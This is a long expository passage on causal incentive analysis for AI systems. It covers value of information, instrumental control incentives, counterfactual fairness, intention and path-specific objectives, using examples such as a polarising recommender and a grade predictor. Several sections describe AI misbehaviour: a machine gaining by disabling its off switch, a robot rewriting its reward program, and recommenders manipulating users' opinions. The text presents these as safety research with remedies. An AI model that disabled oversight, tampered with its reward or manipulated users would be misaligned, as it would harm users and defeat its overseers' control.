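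The proof of completeness constructs a world in which the system needs X. In the simplest version, a hidden number S is either 1 or −1 with equal chances, and the system scores 1 for matching it and −1 otherwise. The system observes X × S, and X is normally 1, so it can score 1 every time by copying what it observes. Setting X to 0 hides S and reduces the expected score to 0, whatever the policy. Any policy that was optimal when X was 1 must therefore change some of its decisions when X is set to 0, because the original decisions would still score 1.

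If the designers hide the school, race no longer has a response incentive, because it has no path to the forecast, but it now has value of information. This should worry the designers, since anything that reveals race could improve the forecast. If they later add home addresses to the predictor's data, and addresses are a good clue to race, training will favour using them to infer race. Everitt and colleagues suggest testing for value of information to catch such problems early.

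### When accuracy rewards unfairness

A response incentive on race or gender is closely related to a definition of fairness proposed by Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute A if

P(D = d had A been a′ | observations, A = a) = P(D = d | observations, A = a)

for every decision d, every set of observations, and every pair of values a and a′. In other words, given what is known about a person, each decision must be as likely as it would have been if their race had been different.

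To check this for the grade predictor, we need functions as well as averages. Suppose each student draws a whole number from 1 to 10, with equal chances. Students in group A attend the lower-scoring school if they draw 1 to 8, and students in group B attend it if they draw 1 or 2. A group A student at that school gets a forecast of 70 and must have drawn 1 to 8. If she had belonged to group B, she would have gone to the other school with any draw from 3 to 8, which is six of the eight possible draws. Her forecast would therefore have had a 75 per cent chance of being 80, so the predictor is counterfactually unfair.

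Attendance rates alone don't determine this figure. If members of group B attended the lower-scoring school on a 9 or 10 instead, the rates would be the same, but the chance would be 100 per cent.

Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. Kusner and colleagues had already shown that a decision can be counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute only if the attribute is upstream of it. Race and gender are both upstream of the forecast, so a badly trained predictor could be unfair with respect to either. But only race has a response incentive, so making the predictor more accurate would eventually remove any unfairness with respect to gender but not the unfairness with respect to race.

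The designers would have to change what the predictor observes or what it is scored on. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) restates a rule from the original work that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that the attribute does not affect. Following the rule here means hiding the school from the predictor, which adds 25 to its squared error.

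### An incentive without feedback

In this diagram, the forecast has no effect on the grade, so the distribution map is constant and steering contributes nothing to the loss. An analysis based on performative prediction would find nothing here, but the diagram shows that training for accuracy rewards forecasts that respond to race.

This shows that incentive analysis covers problems that performative prediction doesn't, but only modestly supports the claim that safety researchers need it. Performative prediction was never meant to explain why a forecast differs between two people. A fairness researcher with an ordinary causal graph and a trained predictor could also find the unfairness, without marking any node as a decision or a utility. Marking those nodes lets the analyst draw a conclusion about every optimal predictor before anyone trains one.

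The two frameworks would overlap if the university tutored students with low forecasts. The forecast would then affect the grade, and the distribution map would vary with the model.

### Commands that a system should follow

Designers sometimes want a response incentive. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that should switch off when told to.

Suppose a machine earns 1 for finishing a job, loses 5 if it carries on while faulty, and gets 0 if it stops. It is faulty 10 per cent of the time, and its overseer orders it to stop exactly when it is faulty. A machine that obeys averages 0.9. One that can't receive the order does best to carry on every time, and averages 0.4 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5). The order's value of information is the difference, 0.5, and every optimal policy obeys the order.

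The incentive is easy to lose. If the designers forget to include damage in the score, carrying on always earns 1, and the best policy is to ignore the order. The incentive also disappears if the machine can observe faults directly. It would still stop when it observed a fault, but it could ignore an overseer who wanted it to stop for some other reason. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) makes the general point that some optimal policies ignore a corrective instruction if it doesn't reach the system through an observation the system needs.

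A response incentive doesn't guarantee obedience, because any change in the decision counts as a response. A machine that sped up when told to stop would still be responding to the order. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the graphical test gives only a yes or no answer, and leave to future work the question of how to make systems respond appropriately. Whether the machine would gain by preventing the order is a separate question about control.

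### Is the fairness test too strict?

Counterfactual fairness can count a decision as unfair even when many people would accept it. Carey and colleagues describe a model that predicts car accidents from a driver's address and marital status. In their diagram, race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents are recorded. Race therefore has a response incentive, but someone might argue that address is a reasonable basis for predicting accidents. A university could defend its use of school in the same way. One refinement, path-specific counterfactual fairness, counts only the effects along paths people judge unfair. Carey and colleagues left a path-specific version of the response incentive to later work.

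They also discuss combining the two tests, so that a system counts as having an incentive to be unfair only if the attribute has both value of information and a response incentive. Under the combined test, the grade predictor would have no incentive to be unfair, whether or not it observes the school.

The combined test gives a different result if the predictor uses school only to guess race. Suppose both schools teach equally well, but biased marking gives group A an average of 72 and group B an average of 78. The best forecasts are then 73.2 for one school and 76.8 for the other, only because their racial mixes differ. Knowing race as well would reduce the squared error by 5.76. Race now has both incentives, so the combined test flags the predictor.

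The distinction is useful, but the combined test may be too lenient. The original predictor passes it with average forecasts for the two groups that differ by 6 points, and the test does not address whether the university should rely on differences between schools. Everitt and colleagues also say that there is still no formal account of when a system uses one variable as a proxy for another.

In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) compare the disparity in a model's predictions with the disparity already present in its training data. They call any increase "introduced unfairness". By this standard, the original grade predictor introduces no unfairness, since the groups' average grades also differ by 6 points. Other predictors can be unfair even when the training data are fair, because they rely on a feature statistically related to the sensitive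 attribute. The loss function affects when training favors relying on such a feature.

### More than one decision

The tests so far assume a single decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the test for value of information to soluble diagrams with several decisions. A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that an analyst can find the best rule for each one without knowing which rules the system followed earlier. The diagram of a system that remembers all its past observations and decisions is always soluble.

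For a soluble diagram, the analyst removes a useless arrow into a decision and then tests the remaining ones again, because each removal can make another arrow useless. The order of removal doesn't affect the result. The diagram admits value of information for an observation exactly when the arrow from that observation to the decision remains at the end.

This was harder to prove for several decisions than for one, because a later decision can make an earlier observation unnecessary. Suppose a system makes two decisions, observes a coin before each, and scores 1 if the second decision matches the coin. The first decision doesn't need the coin, since the second can copy it. To show that the first observation could matter, the proof adds a task that the second decision can complete only by passing on information that depends on the first.

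The result doesn't cover the value of remembering a past decision. If two decisions both affect the score and nothing else is uncertain, the test keeps the arrow from the first to the second. But the system could always make the same first decision, so it wouldn't need to remember it.

van Merwijk and colleagues apply the test to a robot that receives a suggested action from a person at each step. The suggestions can have value of information because they carry information about the reward, which supports an earlier claim that such a robot can learn from orders. The test is available in pycid, an open-source software library, but they left response incentives with several decisions to future work.

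Systems that forget are harder to analyse. In an example from Carey, Lee and Evans, a system observes a coin and makes a first decision. It must then say which side the coin showed, but can observe only that first decision. It can raise its expected score from 0.5 to 1 by using the first decision to record what it saw. No existing general test could determine whether this record might be valuable, so Carey, Lee and Evans had to construct the case by hand.

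They then proved that, for a wide class of diagrams, one condition of a broader test that Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published in 2020 is necessary. Whether the whole test is complete remains open. A recommender that keeps only a rough estimate of its users' opinions, not their full history, may have such a diagram. An analyst could then show that some of its observations are useless, but might not be able to tell whether the rest could ever matter.

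## Finding what the system has reason to influence

Response incentives concern the variables that affect a decision. The recommender's designers are more worried about the variables that the decision affects, such as users' opinions. An analyst can test a variable for two properties. A variable has value of control if the system would score higher were it allowed to set that variable. It has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) if the decision affects the score through that variable.

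### What it is worth to set a variable

In symbols, a variable X has value of control if

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g} E_π[U_g],

where π is a policy, U is the total utility, and g is a new function that replaces the one that normally determines X. On the left, the system chooses only its policy. On the right it also chooses g, which can use the same inputs as the old function. Ross Shachter and David Heckerman described value of control as the most that a decision-maker should pay a wizard to control the variable.

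The definition uses a function rather than a fixed value because some variables are useful only for the information they carry. As Everitt and colleagues explained in 2019, the calorie recommender would benefit from better firmware in the step counter, since a more accurate count would improve its advice. A count fixed at 8,000 every day would give the recommender no information about the user's activity.

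A diagram admits value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility. The minimal reduction is the diagram without arrows from useless observations. The calorie recommender's estimate of walking distance does not meet this condition, because its only path to the user's fitness starts with an arrow that the minimal reduction removes.

Everitt and colleagues show that the test is sound using the fact that some optimal policy ignores all useless observations. If X has no path to the utility in the minimal reduction, replacing its function can't change the score of such a policy. To show completeness, they construct a case where the system benefits from controlling X. If a path from X to the utility avoids the decision, X is normally 0, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and setting X to 1 raises the utility by 1. If the path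 runs through the decision, they reuse the puzzle with the hidden number, but X is normally 0 and the signal is lost unless the system sets X to 1.

In the recommender's diagram, every node except the decision passes the test, including the user's original opinions and the model of the user. Suppose half the users in the invented example hold firm opinions and stay moderate whatever they see. A recommender that can identify these users shows them plain posts and everyone else polarising ones, averaging 0.65 clicks per user. If it could make everyone's original opinions open to change, it would average 0.8, so those opinions have a value of control of 0.15. But it can't, because users held those opinions before it chose any posts.

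Value of control can also miss influence that the system already has. In the simpler version of the example, where all users are open to change, polarising posts earn 0.8 clicks, the highest rate in the table. The recommender would therefore gain nothing from being able to set opinions directly, so opinions have no value of control, even though the recommender gets its clicks by polarising people.

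### Influence through one variable

The ICI is meant to detect this kind of influence. Its definition uses a nested counterfactual, which is one what-if question inside another. Given what the system observes, written pa, there is an ICI on X if

E_π\*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π\*[U | pa]

for every optimal policy π\*. Here d is an alternative decision, and X_d is the value X would have taken if the system had chosen d. U_{X_d} is the utility if X took that value while the real decision kept all its other effects. The 2021 definition doesn't say which d to use, but the version that Carey and colleagues published in 2020 requires a difference for at least one. It could not require one for every d, because choosing the actual decision as d changes nothing.

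For the recommender, the calculation has four steps:

1. Find the optimal policy. It always shows polarising posts and gets 0.8 clicks per user.
2. Pick an alternative decision, which here can only be plain posts.
3. Work out what the user's opinion would be after plain posts. It would be moderate.
4. Keep the polarising posts, but give the user the moderate opinion. The click rate is now 0.4.

Since 0.4 differs from 0.8, there is an ICI on opinion. In the version where each user draws a number from 1 to 10, the whole difference comes from the users who draw 5 to 8, who click only because the posts polarised them.

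Comparing the two policies directly would understate this effect, because their click rates differ by only 0.3. The effect of 0.4 matches the gain from changed users in the earlier split between learning and steering.

Everitt and colleagues of the Causal Incentives Working Group suggest another way to picture the test, which is to give the system two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the utility, there is an ICI on X. Statisticians call the first copy's effect on the utility a natural indirect effect.

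In the second invented recommender, users' opinions don't affect what they click. The same calculation therefore leaves the click rate at 0.8, so there is no ICI on opinion.

The test also works for forecasters. In the example of the coin that responds to its forecast, the optimal forecast has an error of 0.183. If the coin kept the chance of heads that the stable forecast produces, that error would rise to 0.194, so the forecaster has an ICI on the coin.

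### Reading the incentive off the diagram

An analyst can check a diagram for an instrumental control incentive (ICI) without any numerical values. The diagram admits an ICI on a variable X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. X can itself be the utility at the end of the path, so any utility that the decision affects qualifies.

The test needs only two searches. For the recommender, following the arrows forward from the posts reaches influenced opinions and clicks, and following them backward from clicks reaches every other node. Apart from the decision, influenced opinions and clicks are the only nodes on a path from posts to clicks, so only they admit an ICI. An analyst can run tests like this in PyCID, an open-source Python library, by entering the arrows and marking which nodes are decisions and utilities.

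Finding the minimal reduction first is unnecessary, because arrows from observations into the decision make no difference. The diagram has no loops, so a path that starts at the decision can't pass through it again.

Soundness holds because, if no path runs from the decision through X to a utility, then either the decision can't affect X, so X_d always equals X, or X can't affect any utility. In both cases, the two sides of the definition are equal.

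To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues take any path of the right kind and build a simple model around it. The decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal decision is 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had after a decision of 0, the utility falls from 1 to 0, so there is an ICI on X.

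The system doesn't need to observe or model a variable to have an ICI on it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. An accurate diagram therefore needs a node for interests, which the recommender doesn't observe. Since recommendations can change interests, and interests affect later clicks, the diagram admits an ICI on interests.

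The criterion can also be used to compare training methods. *MONA* (2025) uses it to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with a proposed short-sighted form, in which an overseer's approval is part of the reward. For each action, an ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on the current state and reward and on all later states and rewards. A learner trained with the proposed method has a control incentive only on the current state and the two parts of the current reward.

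That result gives stronger grounds for ruling out an incentive than for establishing one. If the diagram is correct and has no such path, no choice of functions can produce the incentive.

### Why the definition changed

The first version of this theory did not distinguish between variables a system would benefit from controlling and variables it can control. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues said that a system had an "intervention incentive" on any variable with positive value of control.

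Carey and colleagues objected that this definition overstated what shapes a system's choices, because it gave a chess program an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation even if the program couldn't bring that about. They proposed a "control incentive", which requires the decision to affect the variable, and illustrated it with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Her students' test results would improve if fewer of them were ill, but her decision can't affect illness. It can affect attendance, so she has a control incentive on attendance but not on illness. The 2021 paper kept both ideas, calling the older one value of control and the newer one an instrumental control incentive.

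The 2019 paper had anticipated part of this objection. It avoided the term "control incentive" because that term should apply only to variables the system can influence. It also argued that testing for value of control is still worthwhile because diagrams are only approximations. Players of a *Super Mario* game have found sequences of moves that make it run arbitrary code, and a system trained on the game could in principle use such a sequence to rewrite its score. A diagram drawn by someone who didn't know about the flaw would have no arrow from the moves to the scoring code. That diagram would admit no ICI on the code, but it would admit value of control if it included the code as a cause of the score.

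Value of control therefore helps designers decide what to protect. If a recommender would gain from changing its users' original opinions, designers should check that its earlier actions did not help form those opinions.

### Possible incentives, strong ones and harmful ones

A diagram may admit an ICI even if the system it describes doesn't have one. If a cautious analyst drew an arrow from opinions to clicks for the second recommender, the diagram would admit an ICI on opinion, although the click rates show that the system has none. Everitt and colleagues expect such cases to be rare. Christopher Meek proved in 1995 that when a graph allows two variables to be dependent, they are dependent under almost all probability distributions, and Everitt and colleagues think a similar result probably holds for incentives.

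But this makes the strength of an incentive more important, and the graphical test can't measure it. The test gives the same result for a recommender that gains 0.4 clicks per user by changing opinions and one that gains 0.0001. An analyst who knows the functions can use the difference between the two sides of the definition as a rough measure, but that difference depends on the alternative decision chosen. For a real recommender, estimating it requires the kind of experiment on moderate users described earlier.

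The ICI also doesn't show in which direction the system would gain by pushing a variable. The machine from the previous section earns 1 for finishing its job, loses 5 if it carries on while faulty, and gets 0 if it stops. It is faulty 10 per cent of the time. Suppose it can disable its off switch before starting work, and that its overseer uses the switch exactly when the machine is faulty.

| What the score includes | Score if the switch works | Score if the machine disables the switch | Best decision |
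|---|---|---|---|
| Finished jobs and damage | 0.9 | 0.4 | Leave the switch alone |
| Finished jobs only | 0.9 | 1.0 | Disable the switch |

Both rows have an ICI on the switch, because the state of the switch affects the score. In the first row the machine gains by keeping the switch working, and in the second it gains by sabotaging it. An analyst who knew only about the ICI could not tell the safe design from the dangerous one.

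Kasirzadeh and Evans address this by separating an ICI from an instrumental goal. A system has an instrumental goal to influence a variable in a particular way only if it has an ICI on that variable and influencing it in that way raises the system's expected reward. By this standard, the machine has an instrumental goal to disable the switch only in the second row. The distinction is useful, but applying it requires information about functions that the diagram leaves out.

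The tests also assume that the system reasons about what its decision causes. Everitt and colleagues note that some systems might instead treat their own choices as evidence about things they can't affect. The definition of an ICI would not describe how those systems choose.

### Incentives and intentions

Several researchers have defined intention with similar causal models, and their definitions don't always agree with the ICI. An ICI on opinion therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the recommender changes opinions in order to get clicks.

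In 2015, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed a definition of intent that involves imagining nodes deleted from an influence diagram to find out which ones the agent intends to control. Everitt and colleagues consider this more refined than the ICI because it picks out only the variables that determine what an optimal policy does, but they say the definition isn't fully formal and may not apply to every diagram.

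*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a more precise version. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

They apply their framework to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In a variant, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. People usually judge pulling the lever to be less permissible in the variant.

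The rough definition fits this judgement. In the original case, someone who wants to minimise deaths would still pull the lever if doing so did not affect the man, so they don't intend his death. In the variant, the trolley would go on to kill the five if it didn't hit the man. Pulling the lever would then achieve nothing, so the person who pulls it intends to hit him.

The ICI gives a different answer in the original case. If the utility is minus the number of deaths, pulling the lever gives −1. If the lever were pulled but the man's fate were what it would have been otherwise, the utility would be 0. Because these values differ, there is an ICI on the man's death, although his death is only a side effect of saving the others. A side effect is free of an ICI only if it does not affect the utility. Designers who penalise harm to a variable create an ICI on that variable, even if the penalty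 makes the system avoid the harm.

Under the first definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024), an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would become just as good once that outcome was guaranteed under it. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

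Ward and colleagues criticise Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition because it implies that an agent can intend outcomes it doesn't believe it can influence. Both definitions still have the same graphical condition as the ICI. Ward and colleagues prove this for their own definition, and the Causal Incentives Working Group reports it for the other. All three tests therefore give the same result about which diagrams make an incentive or intention possible, but they can give different results for a particular system.

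For each invented recommender, the table applies each test to the opinion that the optimal policy produces. In the third row, polarised users click on polarising posts at a rate of 0.2 instead of 0.8, so plain posts are best. In the last row, the click rate depends only on opinion, and is 0.5 for moderate users and 0.8 for polarised users.

| Recommender | Is there an ICI on opinion? | Intended, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rough test? | Intended, by Ward and colleagues' first test? |
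|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes: 0.8 falls to 0.4 | Yes: without influence on opinion, plain posts would be better | No: plain posts to polarised users get only 0.3 |
| Second | No: the rate stays at 0.8 | No: polarising posts would still be better | No: plain posts to polarised users get only 0.5 |
| First, with 0.2 in place of 0.8 | Yes: 0.5 falls to 0.3 | No: plain posts would still be better | No: polarising posts to moderate users get only 0.4 |
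| Only opinion matters | Yes: 0.8 falls to 0.5 | Unclear: both kinds of post would get 0.5 | Yes: plain posts to polarised users get 0.8 |

The first row shows the result of Ward and colleagues' test that is hardest to accept. The recommender shows polarising posts only because they polarise people, yet the test finds no intention to polarise. Polarised users are valuable only to a recommender that also shows them polarising posts, so guaranteeing polarised users would not make plain posts more attractive.

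Ward and colleagues give a fuller definition for agents with several reasons to act. For example, a donor may want to help people, impress friends and pay less tax, but wouldn't donate for any one of these alone. The definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make another action just as good. The answer for the first recommender stays the same, because guaranteeing the clicks alone would be enough, so the smallest set leaves out opinion.

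Their test does better when influencing people is a separate step. Suppose a recommender had to polarise users with a post that nobody clicked on before it could show them posts they liked. If the users were going to become polarised anyway, it could skip the first post, so by this test it intends to polarise them. When the same posts both polarise users and get clicks, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test comes closer to the designers' concern.

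Intention also depends on what an agent believes. In a well-known philosophical example that Ward and colleagues discuss, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend to kill the pedestrian. Judging this requires a model of the world as Louis sees it, but the ICI is usually calculated from a model of the real situation.

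A system can also have several optimal policies. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that can get a user to watch a video either by matching the user's taste or by showing something addictive. Both policies get a perfect score. An ICI has to be present under every optimal policy, so it can't show which of the two the system will learn. A test of intention applies to the policy the system does learn, so intention is more relevant to blaming a system for what it did. The ICI is more useful to designers who haven't trained their system yet.

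### The same influence under another name

Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an ICI on a variable matters in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. An incentive to control a proxy can lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control the variable itself.

Suppose the second recommender's polarising posts get more clicks because they make users angry, and angry users click more. Its diagram then has a path from posts through anger to clicks, and a separate arrow from posts to opinions, with no arrow leaving opinions. There is an ICI on anger but none on opinion, so an analyst who tested only opinion would find nothing wrong. But the posts that make people angriest also polarise them, so the recommender polarises just as many people as it would if changing their opinions increased clicks.

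Analysts can easily create this problem by accident because they choose which variables to include and what to call them. Leaving anger out of the diagram would hide the incentive, just as leaving out opinions hides the first recommender's incentive.

An analyst can guard against this by listing the variables that do have an ICI and asking what else would change if the system influenced each of them. For anger, the answer would include opinions and perhaps sleep or friendships. The diagram shows these effects only if someone has already drawn the relevant arrows, so the analyst may need to rely on other knowledge of the world.

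## Changing the objective to remove an incentive

When a test shows that a recommender has an incentive to change users' opinions, its designers can try to remove that incentive by changing the score. Everitt and colleagues propose scoring the recommender on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of the clicks the user makes. The designers train this model separately and then freeze it. In the new diagram, predicted clicks depend only on the posts and the model, and opinions have no arrow to the score. The diagram therefore admits no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on opinions. It still admits one on predicted clicks, so the recommender benefits from choosing posts that suit the user.

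In the invented recommender example, a model of a moderate user predicts a click rate of 0.5 on plain posts and 0.4 on polarising ones. A recommender scored on these predictions shows plain posts, and its actual click rate falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues add the condition that the model must predict what the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts on that user's opinions. The paper that introduced mechanised causal graphs shows that common practice breaks this condition. Companies usually fit user models to past clicks, so the model reintroduces the effect of posts on people, although the ordinary diagram does not change.

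| Data used to fit the user model | Predicted clicks, plain posts | Predicted clicks, polarising posts | Posts the recommender shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate users | 0.5 | 0.4 | Plain |
| Polarised users | 0.3 | 0.8 | Polarising |
| Past records of both policies, without opinions | 0.5 | 0.8 | Polarising |

Although the pooled records include moderate users, a model trained on them credits posts with clicks that came from changed opinions, because only moderate users saw plain posts and only polarised users saw polarising ones. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it individually. For the invented recommender, this means recording how moderate users respond to a polarising post before it changes them.

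### Delicate parts of the environment

Freezing a user model is one case of a more general method, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) set out in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Designers identify parts of the environment where they should stop trying to describe good behaviour more accurately, and remove the system's incentive to influence those parts. Most work on safe objectives instead tries to improve the description of good behaviour.

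They call a part of the environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. For example, it may be unethical to rank a person's political beliefs at all, let alone to build the ranking into software. In other cases a ranking exists, but the designers can't describe it well enough or can't enforce it. A system that rewrites its own reward function, for instance, also deletes the penalty for rewriting it. The law can also be an obstacle, since a trading system rewarded for moving a share price might be committing market manipulation. Sometimes designers leave a variable out of the reward on purpose, for instance because another system uses it to measure how well this one performs.

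Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also robust to side effects, meaning that a system with no incentive to influence the state is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues' method suits states that are safe from accidents but not from an adversary. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Another example is a program that makes people type out a full command before it deletes their files, which makes accidental deletion unlikely but still lets people delete files on purpose.

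### Counting only some of an action's effects

A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate state. For a single decision, the calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a default action.
2. Work out what the delicate state would be after the default action.
3. For each available action, calculate the score if that action had all its usual effects but the delicate state took the value from step 2.
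4. Train the system to choose the action with the highest score in step 3.

In symbols, the system maximises the expected value of U with the action set to a and the delicate state set to Z_ā, the value it would take under the default action ā. The definition of an ICI uses the same kind of nested counterfactual, but here the designers build it into training so that the system gains nothing by influencing U through the delicate state.

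Suppose the default for the invented recommender is plain posts, which leave users moderate. Plain posts then score 0.5 and polarising posts score 0.4, as with the frozen model. If the designers made polarising posts the default instead, the scores would be calculated as if every user were polarised. Plain posts would score 0.3 and polarising posts 0.8, so the recommender would polarise everyone without having any incentive to do so.

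The method also fails to protect users of the second recommender, which never had an ICI on opinion and would still show polarising posts.

When a system acts repeatedly, the designers also have to assume a policy for its later decisions. They ignore every effect of the present action on later delicate states, including indirect effects through the rest of the environment. The delicate states can still affect everything else. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting diagram admits no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on any delicate state, because no path leads there from the action.

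They describe three ways to set the baseline, which is the value the calculation gives to the delicate state.

| Baseline | How designers set the delicate state | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Simulate how it would develop under a policy they trust | A good simulator of the whole system |
| State | Apply a rule for how it usually develops | Knowledge of its natural course |
| Fixed | Keep it at its recorded value | A measurement, and little expected change |

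Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled and see the other two as rougher substitutes. The incentive returns if the chosen baseline depends, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated.

### Why an experiment is not enough

For the one-step recommender, designers could measure everything they need by showing polarising posts to moderate users. But over several steps, experiments generally can't identify a path-specific effect, however many users take part. Farquhar and colleagues derive this from a theorem that Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl proved in 2005.

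Suppose polarising posts on Monday lead a user to spend more time on the app on Tuesday. The extra time leads to more clicks, and it also changes her opinions, which increases her clicks further. The objective should count the first effect and ignore the second. For that, the designers need to know how often she would click if she spent the longer time on the app but held the opinions she would have had after the shorter time. No experiment can measure this directly, because the same person can't spend both amounts of time on the app on the same Tuesday.

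Designers can estimate the changed objective in a simulator by running it twice with the same random draws and combining the results. Without a simulator, they need further assumptions about how the two hypothetical cases relate, and weaker assumptions may give only upper and lower bounds. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an inaccurate estimate still removes the incentive, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the action. The system may then serve its users less well, but it won't gain by changing the delicate state.

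### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method in a small simulated world, where a system tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route always works but earns a reward of only 1, because the ice cream melts on the way. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it. The system can clear the short route by pushing the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself.

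The person's position is the delicate state, and the baseline keeps it at its present value. The system evaluates the short way as if the person were still there, so barging gains nothing. To judge the results, Farquhar and colleagues also calculated a corrected score that subtracts 11 for barging. They did not train the systems on this correction, because the method is meant for cases in which nobody can write one.

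| System | Behaviour | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10 per cent chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long way, but uses the short way if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The third system sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident, and then takes the short way because the baseline now records the person in the river. A system that ignored the person's position would miss this opportunity and get a lower corrected score. The path-specific system therefore responds to changes in the delicate state but does not deliberately cause them. Whether this is good depends on the case. Someone might reasonably want a robot that has just knocked a person into a river to stop and help, but this objective doesn't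 reward that.

### A simulated recommender

The second experiment used a recommender simulation by Krueger and colleagues, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The recommenders were small neural networks that received a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became slightly more interested in the topics they saw. The networks learned from each batch of clicks, and every 10 steps a selection process replaced the worst networks with copies of the best. Farquhar and colleagues ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with each of 100 random seeds.

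They treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, because they thought a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. They used the path-specific calculation when selecting networks, scoring each one as if its users had the baseline preferences. The fixed baseline used the users' original preferences. The policy baseline used the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random articles, and the state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic slowly grew stronger.

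All three slowed the drift in preferences, the policy baseline slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

Preferences still drifted. Even recommenders that chose articles at random caused some drift, because in this simulation seeing a topic always makes it more appealing. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, which shifts their preferences faster, whether or not its objective rewards this. Users' preferences here are not robust to side effects, so removing the incentive could address only part of the problem.

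One example can show that a state lacks this robustness, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no way to prove that a state has it. They think it is reasonable to assume robustness for things that designers can isolate, such as the code that calculates a reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. But if the shift in users' attitudes in the experiment on X was only a side effect of ranking posts by engagement, then political attitudes are less robust than Farquhar and colleagues hoped.

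The hardest cases arise when the post that interests a user most also happens to radicalise them. The recommender would then push opinions steadily in one direction, even though it has no incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues call this an incentivised side effect and leave it to later work.

### Protecting the reward itself

The same scheme covers several older proposals for preventing reward tampering, in which a system raises its score by interfering with whatever calculates it. Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 1 for each room it cleans and can rewrite its reward program to give 100 per room. An ordinary learner that plans ahead would rewrite the program before cleaning. The reward program is the delicate state, and Farquhar and colleagues interpret four remedies as different ways of choosing its baseline.

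| Remedy | What the designers do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimisation | Evaluate future results with a frozen copy of today's reward function | Fixed |
| Counterfactual reward | Use the reward function that would have resulted from a different policy | Policy |
| Uninfluenceable reward learning | Make what the system learns about its reward independent of its own actions | Policy, often one of taking no action |
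| Decoupled approval | Give feedback on a different action from the one the system took | Policy, with a second draw from the system's own policy |

With a frozen copy of the reward function, the robot values each room at 1 whatever it does to the program, so rewriting the program only wastes time. Decoupled approval instead has the robot take one action while its overseer gives feedback on another, so an action that corrupts the feedback doesn't earn the inflated reward for itself.

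Work on reward tampering often assumes that the reward function can't directly affect the rest of the environment. These remedies share that assumption, which is easier to accept for a reward program than for a person, because a user's opinions affect what they click, who they talk to and how they vote. Farquhar and colleagues' version allows for such effects but requires solving the harder estimation problem. They also note that earlier proposals relied on robustness to side effects without acknowledging it.

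### Which version of a person should count?

A fixed baseline treats the user's present preferences as the standard, which can also cause harm. If the polarised users in the first table were polarised before the recommender existed, a model that predicts their clicks is an accurate model of the original users. The recommender then shows them polarising posts indefinitely, even if some of these users would otherwise have changed their minds.

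Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. In Bob's case, a system that serves his initial preferences leaves him alone if he starts out sceptical of conspiracy theories. If he starts out believing them and later recovers, the policy that best serves his initial preferences is to convert him back. Updating the preferences from time to time may not help, because a converted Bob will report that he likes things as they are.

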